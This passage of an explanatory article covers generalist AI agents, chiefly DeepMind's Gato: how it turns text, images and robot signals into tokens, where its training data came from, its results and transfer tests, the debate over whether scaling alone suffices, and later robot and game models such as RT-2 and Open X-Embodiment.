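# Generalist AI agents: scaling multimodal models with video, reinforcement learning and memory

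## What a generalist agent is, and what scaling one is expected to do

A generalist agent is a single neural network that performs many tasks in many environments with one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The same network might play a video game, answer a question in English and move a robot arm. Researchers call the body or interface that an agent controls its embodiment. Examples include a robot arm, a gamepad, and a keyboard and mouse.

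Gato, a system that the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind published in May 2022, popularised the term "generalist agent". DeepMind's *A Generalist Agent* presents it as one network that plays Atari games, captions images, chats and stacks blocks with a real robot arm. It did few of these things as well as a specialised system could. People were excited about what a bigger version might do, and within days a DeepMind research director announced that achieving human-like general intelligence was now a matter of scale. A much smaller agent learning a much simpler task helps show what he meant and why anyone might doubt it.

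### One game, one network

In Breakout, a 1970s Atari game, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A program, or agent, that plays the game needs a policy, a function that maps what the agent has observed to its next action. Here the observation is the picture on the screen and the action is a joystick movement.

Mnih and colleagues trained a network to be such a policy in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). They shrank each frame to 84 by 84 pixels and fed in the last four together, since a single frame cannot show which way the ball is moving. The network estimated how much score would eventually follow from each available action, and the policy was to take the action with the highest estimate.

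The numbers start out meaningless, and reinforcement learning (RL) makes them useful. RL trains a policy by trial, so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. At first the agent moves at random. For every move it trains on, whether or not the score changed, the training procedure adjusts the estimate for the action taken towards

reward received + γ × (highest estimate at the next step),

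where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later reward count for less. The second term does most of the work. A broken brick raises the estimate for the moment just before it, which in turn raises the estimate for the moment before that, until the credit reaches the paddle movement that sent the ball upwards. Over training the share of random moves falls from all of them to one in ten. The method struggles where rewards are far apart. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on RL and games, gives Montezuma's Revenge as the standard example, because long stretches of that game yield no reward at all.

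Another way to get a policy is to record a skilled person playing Breakout, pair every frame with the button the person pressed, and train the network to predict the button. This is called behaviour cloning. If π(a | o) is the probability that the policy gives to action a after observation o, training lowers −log π(a | o) over all the recorded pairs. The network doesn't need to spend days trying random actions, and nobody needs to define a reward. But a network trained on a mediocre player's recordings learns to play like that player, because the game score has no influence on what it learns.

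The early networks each played one game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), Van Hasselt and colleagues described the aim of the period as a single algorithm, with fixed settings, that learns each game separately. Training on each game took about a week on one graphics processor and used 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second. Plaat reports that the 2015 version of the Atari network beat human-level play on 29 of 49 games, but that a network trained on one game could not play another well. Each new game therefore required training again.

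Even within one game, an agent that reached an unfamiliar level might forget how to play earlier ones, so the designers stored about a million moments of past play and mixed random samples of them into training. Researchers who wanted to train one network on hundreds of games had reason to expect the same problem on a larger scale.

### What language models suggested

By 2022, a single model could already do many different text tasks. A large language model learns to predict the next token, which is one unit of the sequence a model reads or writes (in text, usually a word or part of one). The same model can translate, summarize and answer questions because each of these tasks can be done by continuing a piece of text.

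Developers typically train such a model in two stages. They first pretrain it on a huge, varied dataset without a particular use in mind, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a small amount of data from the intended task. Pretraining is expensive, but developers can fine-tune the same pretrained model for many different tasks.

Breakout fits this format easily. If you cut each frame into patches and turn every patch and button press into a token, a recorded game becomes one long sequence. A robot's camera images and joint movements can also become a sequence, as can a conversation. One commenter in *A generalist agent new DeepMind publication*, a 2022 discussion on the forum LessWrong, summed up the method as "Just tokenize data from all the tasks and feed into a transformer", the transformer being the network design behind most language models. Training such a model to predict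 the button-press tokens in recordings of good play is behaviour cloning. The hope is that a network pretrained on hundreds of games would need only a little fine-tuning to play a new one, instead of training from scratch on 200 million frames.

As DeepMind describes it, when the trained agent plays, the sequence begins with a prompt, such as a demonstration of the task. The game supplies a frame, the software adds the frame's tokens to the sequence, and the network produces an action one token at a time. The game then moves on and the loop repeats. The network can use only a limited stretch of recent tokens, called its context window, which in Gato held 1,024 tokens. If a Breakout frame takes up twenty tokens and a button press one, and the agent acts fifteen times a second, the window covers about three seconds of play. That is long enough for returning a ball but too short for remembering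 which room of a maze the agent has already searched.

Work on language models also suggested that larger models perform better. Researchers had fitted fairly smooth curves, called scaling laws, relating a model's performance to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. Gato had 1.18 billion parameters, or weights, while GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had 175 billion. The Decoder's *Deepmind*, an article on the release, attributes Gato's small size mainly to the robot arm, which needed faster responses than a larger network could give. There seemed to be plenty of room to scale up, since one participant in the LessWrong discussion estimated that Gato's training would have cost about $49,000 at public cloud prices, against more than $11 million for PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time.

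### "It's all about scale now"

The research director was Nando de Freitas. On 14 May 2022 he replied on Twitter to an opinion piece in The Next Web, which had compared Gato to a console with 600 games stored on it, rather than one game that a person could play in 600 ways. He wrote, "My opinion: It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" The remaining work, he said, included making the models bigger, safer, more efficient in their use of computing power and faster at sampling, along with "smarter memory, more modalities, INNOVATIVE DATA, on/offline". He said that solving these "scaling challenges" would deliver artificial general intelligence (AGI).

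In this list, modalities are kinds of input and output, such as text, images, sound and movement. Faster sampling means less time to produce each token, which matters a good deal for a robot. He did not explain "on/offline", but the terms have standard meanings in RL. Offline learning uses a fixed set of recordings, while online learning uses experience that the agent gathers as it trains. He did not mention video, though it would fit under either modalities or data.

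This is a broad notion of scale. Adding parameters does not by itself give a model a longer memory, and de Freitas himself called for research on it, naming S4, a network design for handling very long sequences. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the best-known critic of the claim, granted in his reply that de Freitas knew size alone would not be enough. Hardly anyone seems to have held the narrow claim that a larger Gato with more of the same data would become generally intelligent. The wider claim is that the remaining problems are engineering problems of a known kind, and that no missing principle stands in the way. It is more plausible but also harder to test, since a defender can count almost any later invention as "scaling". It does exclude some ideas, such as the need for "philosophy about symbols", which de Freitas rejected because, he wrote, big networks have no trouble creating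 and manipulating symbols for themselves. Marcus thought the field would have to learn from how humans reason and represent concepts.

The press overstated the claim. The headline of *'The Game is Over'*, a report for the Independent (Cuthbertson, 2022), described DeepMind itself as on the verge of human-level AI. In the same report, another researcher asked de Freitas how far Gato was from passing a real Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell the machine from a person, and he answered "Far still". He also wasn't speaking for everyone at DeepMind. His colleague Murray Shanahan wrote "Maybe scaling is enough. Maybe", and according to The Decoder he saw little evidence in Gato that scaling alone would lead to human-level generalisation.

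Marcus complained mostly that such systems were unreliable, mixing brilliant results with errors that would make a parent take a child to a neurologist. A participant in the LessWrong discussion raised a more basic problem, which was that Gato learned by copying demonstrations. Scaling up such a system also requires scaling up the demonstrations, the participant argued, and most of the intelligence then comes from them. A system that could experiment, plan in simulation and adjust itself would eventually improve faster. Another participant asked whether a giant Gato could automate every job in the economy only after training on every job, or whether it would at some point begin to handle jobs it had not been trained on.

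### Human-level, general, transformative

De Freitas wrote of AGI and did not define it. Three terms tend to run together in this debate, and they measure different things.

"Human-level" compares a system with people at a particular task. The Atari network played Breakout at above human level but could do nothing else, so a system can be human-level without being general.

AGI is about breadth, but people disagree on how much and what kind. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) used Wikipedia's definition at the time, which was that an AGI could perform any intellectual task that a human can. The columnist at The Next Web instead required the ability to learn new things without prior training. In the LessWrong discussion, people asked whether Gato was already AGI, and the answers ranged from yes to "proto-AGI" to no.

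Holden Karnofsky introduced the term "transformative AI" for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He defined it by its effect on the world, as AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial ...". Because that leaves so much to judgement, he added a second definition, which a system can meet in any one of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could perform the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide, or over half of all wages, at roughly the cost of employing people. Or it could itself be the technology that drives the transition, such as sufficiently advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons. Karnofsky notes that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought anything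 meeting the second would quite likely meet the first.

The definition of transformative AI sets a very high bar, and Luke Muehlhauser says in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encounter it underestimate how high. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change after the industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death and of both world wars. A technology that reshapes only a few industries falls well short. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out a weakness in the definition, which is that it is far from obvious what it would mean for advances in AI to bring about change "comparable to the industrial revolution", even if AI did outperform people in a wide array of jobs.

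Karnofsky's first definition also concerns what AI actually brings about, which depends on cost, law and how fast firms adopt it. Transformative capability is narrower, and means that AI is able to cause a change of that size, whether or not the change has happened yet. This does not require AGI, since a system that could run a whole programme of scientific research might qualify even if it couldn't fold a shirt. Karnofsky also expected that anything deserving the name AGI would probably count as transformative, because it would meet the condition about jobs. So if de Freitas was right about AGI, transformation would very likely follow, though it might also happen if he was wrong.

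### The proposal, link by link

The full proposal goes somewhat beyond the thread of May 2022, since it names video and aims at transformation. It runs as follows.

1. One network can hold many tasks. Learning the two-hundredth game does not ruin the first.
2. The tasks help each other. Training on some improves performance on others, which researchers call transfer, and the benefit reaches held-out tasks, those kept out of training as a test. (When training on one task harms another, they speak of negative transfer.)
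3. Video supplies the missing experience. Recordings that include the actions taken are scarce, whereas footage of people doing things is abundant, and an agent can learn from it even though it contains no record of which button anyone pressed.
4. RL lifts the agent above its demonstrations, so that the skill of the people it copied is no longer the ceiling.
5. Memory extends the agent from seconds of play to work that lasts for days or weeks.
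6. Scale does the rest. With more parameters, data and computing power the remaining failures shrink away, and no further principle is necessary.
7. The result would have transformative capability.

The transfer link matters more than the third link, learning from video. If video teaches agents too little, a company with enough money can pay people to record more demonstrations. But if transfer is weak, learning from video is in doubt too, because it is itself a kind of transfer, and the agent can do only the tasks it was trained on. Such an agent might still be very valuable, but someone would have to supply training for every job in advance, which is impossible for jobs nobody has thought of yet. Gato tested the first link most directly.

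## How Gato put 604 tasks into one network

A transformer takes only a sequence of tokens as input, so much of Gato's design consists of rules for turning sentences, screenshots, joystick presses and the force in a robot's elbow into tokens. The network itself is a fairly ordinary language-model transformer with 24 layers, which DeepMind's researchers trained in nearly the usual way.

### Everything becomes a token

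Text and joystick moves are both easy to turn into numbers. A standard tool splits text into pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000, numbered 0 to 31,999. An Atari joystick with its button allows at most 18 moves, so each move can be represented by its number in a list. Gato uses the numbers 0 to 1,023 for choices of this kind. These overlap with the numbers for text, so the same number can mean part of a word in one sequence and a joystick direction in another, and the network has to infer which from the surrounding tokens.

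Robots are harder because joint angles, speeds and torques (turning forces) vary continuously, and different bodies report them on very different scales. Gato first squeezes each reading x with a formula from audio engineering called mu-law encoding:

F(x) = sgn(x) × ln(μ|x| + 1) / ln(μM + 1), with μ = 100 and M = 256.

Here sgn(x) is the sign of x, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula maps readings between −256 and 256 to values between −1 and 1, and the software clips anything beyond that. It then divides the range from −1 to 1 into 1,024 bins of equal width and adds 32,000 to the bin's number, so that the result differs from the numbers used for text.

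Suppose a sensor in the elbow measures a torque of 5 newton-metres. Then F(5) = ln(501) / ln(25,601) = 6.217 / 10.150 ≈ 0.612. That is about 80.6% of the way from −1 to 1, so the reading falls in bin 825, counting from zero, and becomes token 32,825. The logarithm makes bins much narrower for small readings than for large ones, which gives a robot the precision it needs for delicate movements. A bin covers about 0.0002 units near zero, about 0.1 near 5, and about 2 near 100.

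Gato doesn't squeeze the torques it sends out, because every environment in its data already accepts commands between −1 and 1. A command of 0.3 lies 65% of the way along that range, so it falls in bin 665 and becomes token 32,665. When Gato produces token 32,665 during a task, the software reverses the calculation and sends the motor a command of about 0.3.

Gato cuts each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and a small image network turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that the transformer can process. Text, button presses and torques instead become tokens from a vocabulary, and a lookup table gives the vector for each token. Each patch takes up one place in the sequence, as a token does, and Gato adds a learned vector that marks where in the image the patch came from.

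The pieces then go into a fixed order, one moment of play after another. Each moment starts with the observation, whose image patches run from top left to bottom right, followed by a separator and then the action.

### The network is graded only on words and actions

Training adjusts the weights, written θ, to lower this loss:

L(θ) = − Σ_b Σ_l m(b, l) × log p_θ(s_l | s_1, …, s_(l−1))

The sum runs over every sequence b in a training batch and every position l in that sequence. The last factor is the log of the probability that the network gives to the token that came next, s_l, given all the tokens before it. The mask m(b, l) equals 1 if the token is text or part of an action, and 0 if it is an image patch, a sensor reading or anything else the agent observed. Without the mask, this would be the usual loss for a language model.

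Gato's training on control tasks is behaviour cloning, and the network isn't scored on predicting what the screen will show next. A 1,024-token sequence of prose therefore gives it about a thousand predictions to learn from, but the same length of Atari play gives it fewer than fifty, because nearly all of those tokens represent images.

### A demonstration that lasts three seconds

A network that performs hundreds of tasks has to identify which one it has been given. DeepMind describes Gato as deciding from its context whether to produce text, torques or button presses. The observation is often enough to identify the task, since no other task looks like Breakout. But two tasks for the same simulated robot arm can start from identical images and differ only in what the arm should do.

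The researchers used demonstrations rather than labels to show Gato which task to perform. In a quarter of the training sequences, they put part of another recording of the same task, by the same expert, before the main one. Half of these excerpts came from the end of the recording, where the goal is usually visible (for example, one block on top of another), and half came from anywhere in it. After training, they also prompted Gato with a recording of a successful attempt when it performed a control task.

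Only a small part of that recording fits in Gato's context window. Each step of an Atari game takes 22 tokens, including the separator, so the window holds 46 complete steps. That is 3.1 seconds of play if the agent chooses a move every fourth frame, as Atari agents usually do.

By default, the prompt is the first 1,024 tokens of the demonstration, which fills the window. Each new step of play then pushes out 22 of those tokens, so the demonstration is gone after about three seconds. The researchers reduced this effect by letting the network reuse stored calculations from tokens that had already left the window, which helped even though they had not trained Gato that way. Three seconds of Breakout is enough to show which game it is and perhaps what sort of play is wanted, but not enough to teach the game. The researchers had hoped a prompt might be enough for unfamiliar tasks, but they found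 that demonstrations were too long for the window and changed the weights by fine-tuning instead.

### Where the recordings came from

*One Model, Hundreds of Tasks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, counts 595 simulated tasks among Gato's 604, along with seven that combine images with language and one in which a real robot stacks blocks. The remaining task is plain text. The table groups the tasks by source and gives the share of training the researchers allotted to each group.

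| Source | Tasks | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| 3D mazes and puzzles seen in first person (DM Lab) | 254 | 9% |
| Simulated bodies such as walkers and pendulums (DM Control Suite, in four versions) | 110 | 18% |
| Atari games | 79 | 20% |
| Written instructions in a small grid world (BabyAI) | 46 | 9% |
| Simulated robot arm (Meta-World) | 45 | 9% |
| Simulated bodies assembled from varying parts (Modular RL) | 38 | 8% |
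| Games with computer-generated levels (Procgen) | 16 | 5% |
| Block stacking, a virtual playroom and a few others | 8 | 7% |
| Text, and images with text | 8 | 15% |

Gato's 604 tasks are less varied than they sound, and fall into perhaps a dozen kinds. More than 40% of them take place in DM Lab. The four versions of the Control Suite share many of the same bodies, but present them as sensor readings or as pictures, or randomly alter their physical properties.

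Other AI systems produced most of the recordings for the simulated tasks. For each Atari game, the researchers trained a separate RL agent, with about four times as much play as the 2015 Atari network had needed, and recorded it. In BabyAI, a hand-written program supplied the demonstrations. The researchers then kept only attempts that scored at least 80% of the best performance the expert could sustain. Gato learned by copying these attempts, so it never had to discover how to play for itself. Hundreds of specialised agents had already done that through extensive training.

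### What one set of weights could do

The researchers scored Gato on a scale where 0% matches the performance of an agent making random moves and 100% matches that of the expert that supplied the recordings. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. The scale applies only to simulated control. The other 150 or so tasks therefore include captioning and text, which had no expert for comparison.

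Half of an expert's score is a modest standard, and Gato's results above it varied widely. On the simulated robot arm, Gato passed 50% in 44 of 45 tasks and 80% in 35, but 90% in only three. On the Control Suite tasks that supply sensor readings, it passed 50% in 21 of 30. In BabyAI, it passed 80% on nearly every level. It scored 75% on the hardest level, which combines all the others, while two earlier systems trained on that level alone with a million demonstrations scored 77% and 90%. Its language was poor. It could write rough captions for photographs and hold a rudimentary conversation, but its replies were often shallow or wrong.

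The Atari results give the clearest measure of how much performance Gato lost by sharing one network across tasks. Gato matched or beat the average human in 23 of the 51 games, and more than doubled the human score in 11. When the researchers trained a version on Atari alone, it beat the average human in 44. In the other seven, the experts it learned to copy had themselves scored below humans.

The researchers took this large gap of 21 games as a sign that a bigger Gato would do better, which is reasonable if the network was too small. But only a fifth of Gato's training was on Atari, so it may have had too little practice, or the other tasks may have interfered. The comparison can't separate these explanations. It does show that in 2022, training on Atari alone produced a better Atari player than training on all 604 tasks.

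Gato did comparatively well on the real robot. It had to stack a red object on a blue one with a green one in the way, and the objects had awkward shapes, some with slanted sides that make a stack slide apart. On shapes absent from its training data, Gato succeeded 50.2% of the time, compared with 49% for the best earlier system, which was built only for stacking. On familiar shapes, the figures were 75.6% and 74.6%. These differences are too small to show that Gato was better, but its generality did not measurably hurt its performance on this task.

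### Four tasks that Gato had not seen

These results are all for tasks that were in the training data. To test whether training on many tasks helps with a new one, the researchers removed four tasks before training began. They then fine-tuned on a limited number of demonstrations of each and compared four starting points: a network pretrained on everything else, one pretrained only on the new task's own family (other Atari games, for instance), one pretrained only on text and images, with no control tasks, and one with random weights. Each comparison required training a network from scratch, so they used a smaller Gato with 364 million parameters.

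In the first task, the agent moves a cart along a track to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. Pretraining on everything worked best, followed by pretraining on tasks from the same family. Pretraining on text and images was no better than starting from random weights, which isn't surprising, since the agent receives only sensor readings in this task.

The second task was assembly with the simulated robot arm, also without pictures. The top results came in the same order, but pretraining on everything gave a smaller advantage, which held regardless of how many demonstrations the researchers supplied. The network pretrained only on text and images did worse than one that started from random weights, an example of negative transfer.

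In the third task, an agent gathers apples in a 3D world, with a maximum score of 19. Pretraining on other DM Lab tasks already brought the network close to that score, leaving little room for improvement, and adding the rest of the data did not help. Pretraining on text and images did help a network that had no control experience. The researchers guess that DM Lab's scenes look natural enough for practice at captioning photographs to carry over.

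The fourth was the Atari game Boxing, where two boxers seen from above try to punch each other. Pretraining hurt here, as the network with random weights did better than all three pretrained ones, including the one trained on dozens of other Atari games. The researchers suggested that Boxing looks too different from the rest of the data. They may well be right, but that would be a problem for a general agent, since new tasks often look unlike old ones.

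*One Model, Hundreds of Tasks* described the gains on three of these four tasks as more interesting than one network doing the work of 600. These are the right results to look at, but they cover only four tasks. Only the first two show that training on distant tasks added anything to training on closely related ones, and the gain in the second was small. The researchers also reported each network's best smoothed score at any point in fine-tuning. This makes all the networks look better than they would in practice, because a user would not know in advance when to stop.

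### Blue on green

To test adaptation on the real robot, the researchers had Gato stack a blue object on a green one. Every stacking demonstration in its training data, simulated or real, had put red on blue. A person used a 3D mouse to steer the arm through 500 demonstrations of the new task, totaling two hours and 45 minutes, and the researchers fine-tuned Gato on these and a small proportion of simulated ones. Gato then succeeded in 60% of its attempts. A network trained from random weights to copy the blue-on-green demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts, or 0.5%. That network usually moved toward the blue object and sometimes lifted it onto the green one, but the stack almost never stayed up.

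That difference is clearly not noise, and it has practical value because Gato learned a usable new skill from less than three hours of a person's time. But it doesn't show that training on Atari, conversation and captioning helped. Gato had already practised stacking with the same arm and only had to swap the colours, while the other network had to learn to see, reach, grip and balance from 500 examples. Comparing Gato with a network pretrained on stacking alone would settle whether the other tasks contributed.

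The researchers ran a similar comparison in simulation, fine-tuning on unfamiliar object shapes. The network pretrained only on stacking did best overall, ahead of the one pretrained on everything. A network pretrained only on the Control Suite also beat the one pretrained on everything, both before any fine-tuning and after a lot of it. So most of the 60% probably came from the red-on-blue practice.

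### Was it only distillation?

Results like these divided people who build such systems. In a long comment that others discussed, one machine learning researcher said he was underwhelmed by Gato and unsure what it was meant to demonstrate. Gato could clearly pack a large number of existing policies into a single network, but he thought it clearly did nothing more.

This kind of packing is called distillation, which means training one network to reproduce the behaviour of others. The critic compared Gato to a cloud folder that holds hundreds of trained agents, with a script that picks the right one. Prompting Gato is like choosing a file. As with the folder, a person still has to fine-tune something for a new task, and Gato can't do that for itself. He also proposed a baseline that DeepMind had left out, which was to fine-tune the expert closest to the new task. Gato needed an expert to copy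 for each game, so these experts already existed. Using one would be smaller and cheaper to run, and would avoid the cost of training Gato.

Oliver Sourbut, who said he was playing devil's advocate, made a similar case in more detail. He pointed out that the original Atari networks had about a million parameters each, roughly a thousandth of Gato's. His comparison can be extended by dividing Gato's 1.18 billion parameters among its 604 tasks, which gives nearly two million each. That was enough room to store every task more or less separately. Sourbut guessed that Gato did something like this, with the early layers recognising the task from the form of its tokens and the later ones sending it down its own path. He thought the tasks shared mostly the ability to make sense of images, and he saw no sign of a common core of planning or strategy.

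Sourbut acknowledged that this is a guess about what happens inside the network, and he listed ways to check it. Researchers could test how early in the network a simple classifier can tell which task is running, or leave image-based tasks out of pretraining to see whether the benefit disappears. They could also compare Gato's size and running cost with those of its experts. If Gato compared favorably, he said, it might be a valuable new method of distillation, and he would have preferred DeepMind to present it that way.

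Another participant pointed out that the comparison with a folder assumes the experts are available, and often they aren't. The demonstrations may come from people, or from a program that needs information a real robot lacks, such as the exact position of every object in a simulator. For blue on green, for example, the only expert was a person with a 3D mouse. The critic answered that he had used RL agents as shorthand for all the sources, and that the control results people were excited about came overwhelmingly from such agents. He also said that benefiting from transfer doesn't require a generalist. One can pretrain on only a few closely related tasks, and according to DeepMind's own evidence that often works better.

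He overstated his case when he described the transfer results as mostly or entirely negative. The network trained on everything came first on the cart and the assembly task. But the effect was small, both tasks were simple and had no pictures, and the stacking results suggest the opposite.

### The surprise was that it worked at all

Gwern Branwen, an essayist who had argued for years that larger networks would keep improving, was impressed that one network could learn so many tasks at once, which the critics took for granted. Learning several Atari games at once used to be very hard because training on one game damaged performance on the others. Less than four years before Gato, researchers had considered it a triumph when careful engineering let a single network play 57 Atari games with mediocre results. DeepMind had now added robots, mazes, text and captions, done nothing special to keep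 the tasks apart, and found that one network could learn them together. Gwern concluded that multi-task learning was one more problem that goes away with scale.

The training method probably deserves part of the credit. The earlier attempts used RL, where games with large scores can dominate training and the data keeps changing because the agent's own play produces it. Engineers had to design around both problems. Gato only predicted recorded actions, so its loss had the same units whether the action was a punch or a torque, and its data didn't change. Gwern's point about coexistence still holds, but the evidence covers copying many experts at once, which is easier than learning many tasks at once by trial and error.

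Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind who had not worked on Gato, was not surprised even that the tasks could coexist in one network. He reasoned that if each kind of task used a tenth of the network, it would still have more than a hundred million parameters, which is plenty for robotics or Atari. He said he had only skimmed the results. He was not much interested in an agent that was worse than the specialists at most tasks and no better at any new one. A new ability that came from the combination would have impressed him, such as a robot following an arrow that a person had drawn on a picture, which separate systems probably couldn't manage.

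On this evidence, Gato established the first link of the proposal in a limited form. One network can learn hundreds of tasks without careful engineering, provided that there are experts to copy, though in Atari this meant succeeding at 21 fewer games. The second link, transfer, held between closely related tasks. For example, practice stacking red blocks on blue ones helped with stacking blue on green. Transfer between distant tasks was slight at best, and in Boxing even training on related tasks did not help.

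Shah attributed that failure to the training data, and if he is right, the result is less discouraging than it looks. He argued that a network learns a proper concept of an object only if its training data varies in so many connected ways that no shortcut will work. Atari games hardly vary at all. The ball in Breakout is always the same few pixels, so a network can score well by reacting to those pixels, but what it learns that way is useless in Boxing. Shah cited research on CoinRun, a game with computer-generated levels, in which researchers found recognisable visual features inside a trained network only for the parts of the game that varied from level to level. Networks trained on real photographs develop such features in most of their layers, and they often do well on new tasks.

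Shah's account fits the Boxing result and the apple-gathering result, where the photographs helped. It doesn't cover the small gains on the cart and the assembly task, since neither involves pictures. Four tasks can't confirm an explanation that he had largely formed before Gato appeared. Unlike the critics' view, though, his explanation predicts that adding another thousand simulated games would do little to help Gato learn a new one, while recordings of the real world, where everything varies together, should help even if they cover fewer tasks.

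## Whether training on many tasks helps with new ones

Training on other tasks helped Gato modestly on two of four held-out tasks and hurt it on one, which left the question of transfer unsettled. Later researchers report much larger gains, but many of their comparisons mix transfer with other advantages. For example, a generalist may beat a specialist at Breakout because it is a bigger network or had more training on Breakout. To isolate transfer, researchers have to train the same network twice on the same recordings of the target task and add recordings of other tasks in only one run, but few of them do exactly this.

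### Five Atari games kept back

Google researchers published a larger Atari test in the same month as Gato. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained one transformer on 41 games and held out five: Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and StarGunner. They chose these five to cover different genres, such as mazes, ball games and shooters.

Their recordings came from Atari agents at every stage of learning, so behaviour cloning would have copied a lot of bad play along with the good. The researchers avoided this by conditioning on a desired score. After the tokens for each frame, they inserted the score that the recorded player went on to collect, followed by the action. The network learned which actions tend to come before high scores and which before low ones.

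In a live game nobody knows the future score, so the network predicts one first. It gives a probability P(R) to each possible future score R, and the software then draws a score with probability proportional to

P(R) × exp(κ × (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low)), with κ = 10.

Here R_low and R_high are the lowest and highest scores on the scale, −20 and 100 (the researchers counted every reward as −1, 0 or +1). The exponential favours high scores, but very improbable ones remain rare. It multiplies the probability of a score of 60 by e⁵, or about 148, relative to a score of 0. The software will therefore draw 60 more often than 0 even if the network assigns 60 a probability a hundred times lower, but not if that probability is a million times lower. The network then outputs an action that fits the score drawn.

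This single network typically reached 126% of human performance on its 41 games, while the recordings it learned from averaged 101%. It beat a version trained by behaviour cloning in 31 games. Networks that were each trained on a single game still did better.

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 1% of the available recordings for each of five held-out games, and it beat every rival method on all of them. They did not train the same transformer from scratch on that 1%, so its lead doesn't show how much pretraining helped. They did make that comparison for conservative Q-learning, an offline RL method, and pretraining on the 41 other games beat training from scratch. Training on some Atari games can evidently help with others, and Boxing may have been an unlucky choice of test game for Gato.

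### Starting from a vision-language model

Gato learned text, images and control together, starting from random weights. Most of the stronger results since then come from training a vision-language model further on robot or game recordings. A vision-language model is a large network that has already learned from web data to describe pictures and answer questions about them.

In *PaLM-E*, Driess, Xia and colleagues (2023) converted camera images into vectors of the kind Google's language model PaLM uses for words, and placed them in the middle of sentences. The model then wrote a plan in plain text, such as finding a sponge and then picking it up, and separate controllers carried out each step.

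Their clearest test of transfer used a simulated robot that grasps and stacks objects, with just 320 examples for each of two planning tasks. A model trained only on data from that environment succeeded 31% of the time on one task and 33% on the other. When they trained the same model on the same examples mixed with data from other robots and a large amount of general image and text data, it succeeded about 74% of the time on both. This is the right comparison because both versions began from the same pretrained networks and had the same task examples.

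It is less clear what transferred. Robot data made up only 8.9% of the mixture, so the improvement could have come mostly from captions and questions about photographs. Another result suggests that the model's main weakness was in identifying separate objects. The researchers replaced the standard image encoder with one designed to divide a scene into objects and trained the model on that environment alone. It scored 82.5% and 76.2%, so the better scene representation helped at least as much as all the extra data.

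PaLM-E's controllers gained nothing from the web data because they were separate networks. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) removed the separate controllers by having the vision-language model output the movements itself. They divided each dimension of movement into 256 steps and numbered each step. An action was then a string of eight numbers: one for whether the task is finished, three for how far to move the gripper, three for how far to turn it and one for how far to open it. The model received a camera image and a question, such as what the robot should do to pick up a can, and output the string. Researchers call this kind of model a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Brohan and colleagues also included web data in this training, which helped the model retain what it had learned before.

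All the systems compared learned from the same robot recordings, which 13 robots made in an office kitchen over 17 months. RT-2 was no better than RT-1, an earlier policy, at tasks in those recordings, but it succeeded about twice as often with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. It did more than three times as well on commands that required outside knowledge, such as moving a can to the person with glasses.

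RT-1 and RT-2 had the same robot data, but RT-1 had 35 million parameters and the largest RT-2 had 55 billion, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of web pretraining. A better control is a version of RT-2 with 5 billion parameters that the researchers trained on the robot data from random weights. It performed very poorly, so web pretraining did matter, at least for a network of that size. Pretraining taught the robot which object to pick up and where to put it, but, as Brohan and colleagues state, it added no physical skills beyond those in the robot data.

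Writing actions as text is also slow. The largest RT-2 could produce only one to three actions a second, even on a cluster of Google's chips. Many later robot models instead have an action head, an additional network that reads the vision-language model's internal state and outputs continuous movements, often several steps at a time. This avoids rounding every movement to one of 256 values, but the action head has to be trained on robot data alone.

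### One policy for several robot arms

Robot recordings are scarce, and each laboratory tends to have its own robot. If data from one robot helped train another, laboratories could pool their recordings. In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) collected more than a million recordings of 22 kinds of robot from laboratories around the world, and trained policies on recordings from the nine robot arms available at the time.

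They used the same format as RT-2, with seven numbers for the gripper's movement and one for stopping, but otherwise did little to align the robots. The same numbers could mean a position on one arm and a speed on another, and the cameras stood in different places, so the network had to identify the arm it was controlling from the image.

The researchers first trained RT-1's network design on data from all nine robot arms and compared it with the same design trained on one laboratory's data. For laboratories with small datasets, the version trained on all the data had an average success rate 1.5 times as high. This comparison isolates transfer well because the two versions differed only in whether they were also trained on the other robots' data.

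Pooling data lowered success rates where a laboratory already had plenty of its own. The rate fell from 92% to 73% on Google's robot, and from 40% to 27% in tests at Stanford on a WidowX arm. O'Neill and colleagues concluded that the network was too small to absorb such a large and varied dataset. The 55-billion-parameter RT-2, trained on the pooled data, scored 91% and 50% on the same two tests. But it was still compared with the small specialist model, so RT-2's larger size and web pretraining could account for much of the recovery.

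They made a fairer comparison with two large models. Both had 55 billion parameters and were trained on web data and the Google robot's recordings, but only one was also trained on the other arms' data. The researchers tested both models on the Google robot, using skills that appeared only in the WidowX recordings. The model without the other arms' data succeeded 27.3% of the time and the model with it 75.8%. When they left out the WidowX dataset that contained these skills and kept the rest, success fell to 42.8%. Most of the gain therefore came from recordings of a different robot performing the same skills. On unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, the other robots' data made almost no difference (62% without it and 61% with it).

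The results from O'Neill and colleagues are good evidence that a skill can transfer from one arm with a gripper to another. They don't show that a policy can control a robot it wasn't trained on, because every robot tested was also in the training data. The tests also didn't include robots with very different sensors or ways of moving.

### Keyboard and mouse

Computer games have the same problem of mismatched controls. Designers of Minecraft agents often gave them special commands that exist in no other game. ByteDance's *Game-TARS* (2025) replaced these with the controls people use, so the agent can move the mouse by some distance, click a button or press keys. Recordings of any computer game or office software then have the same format.

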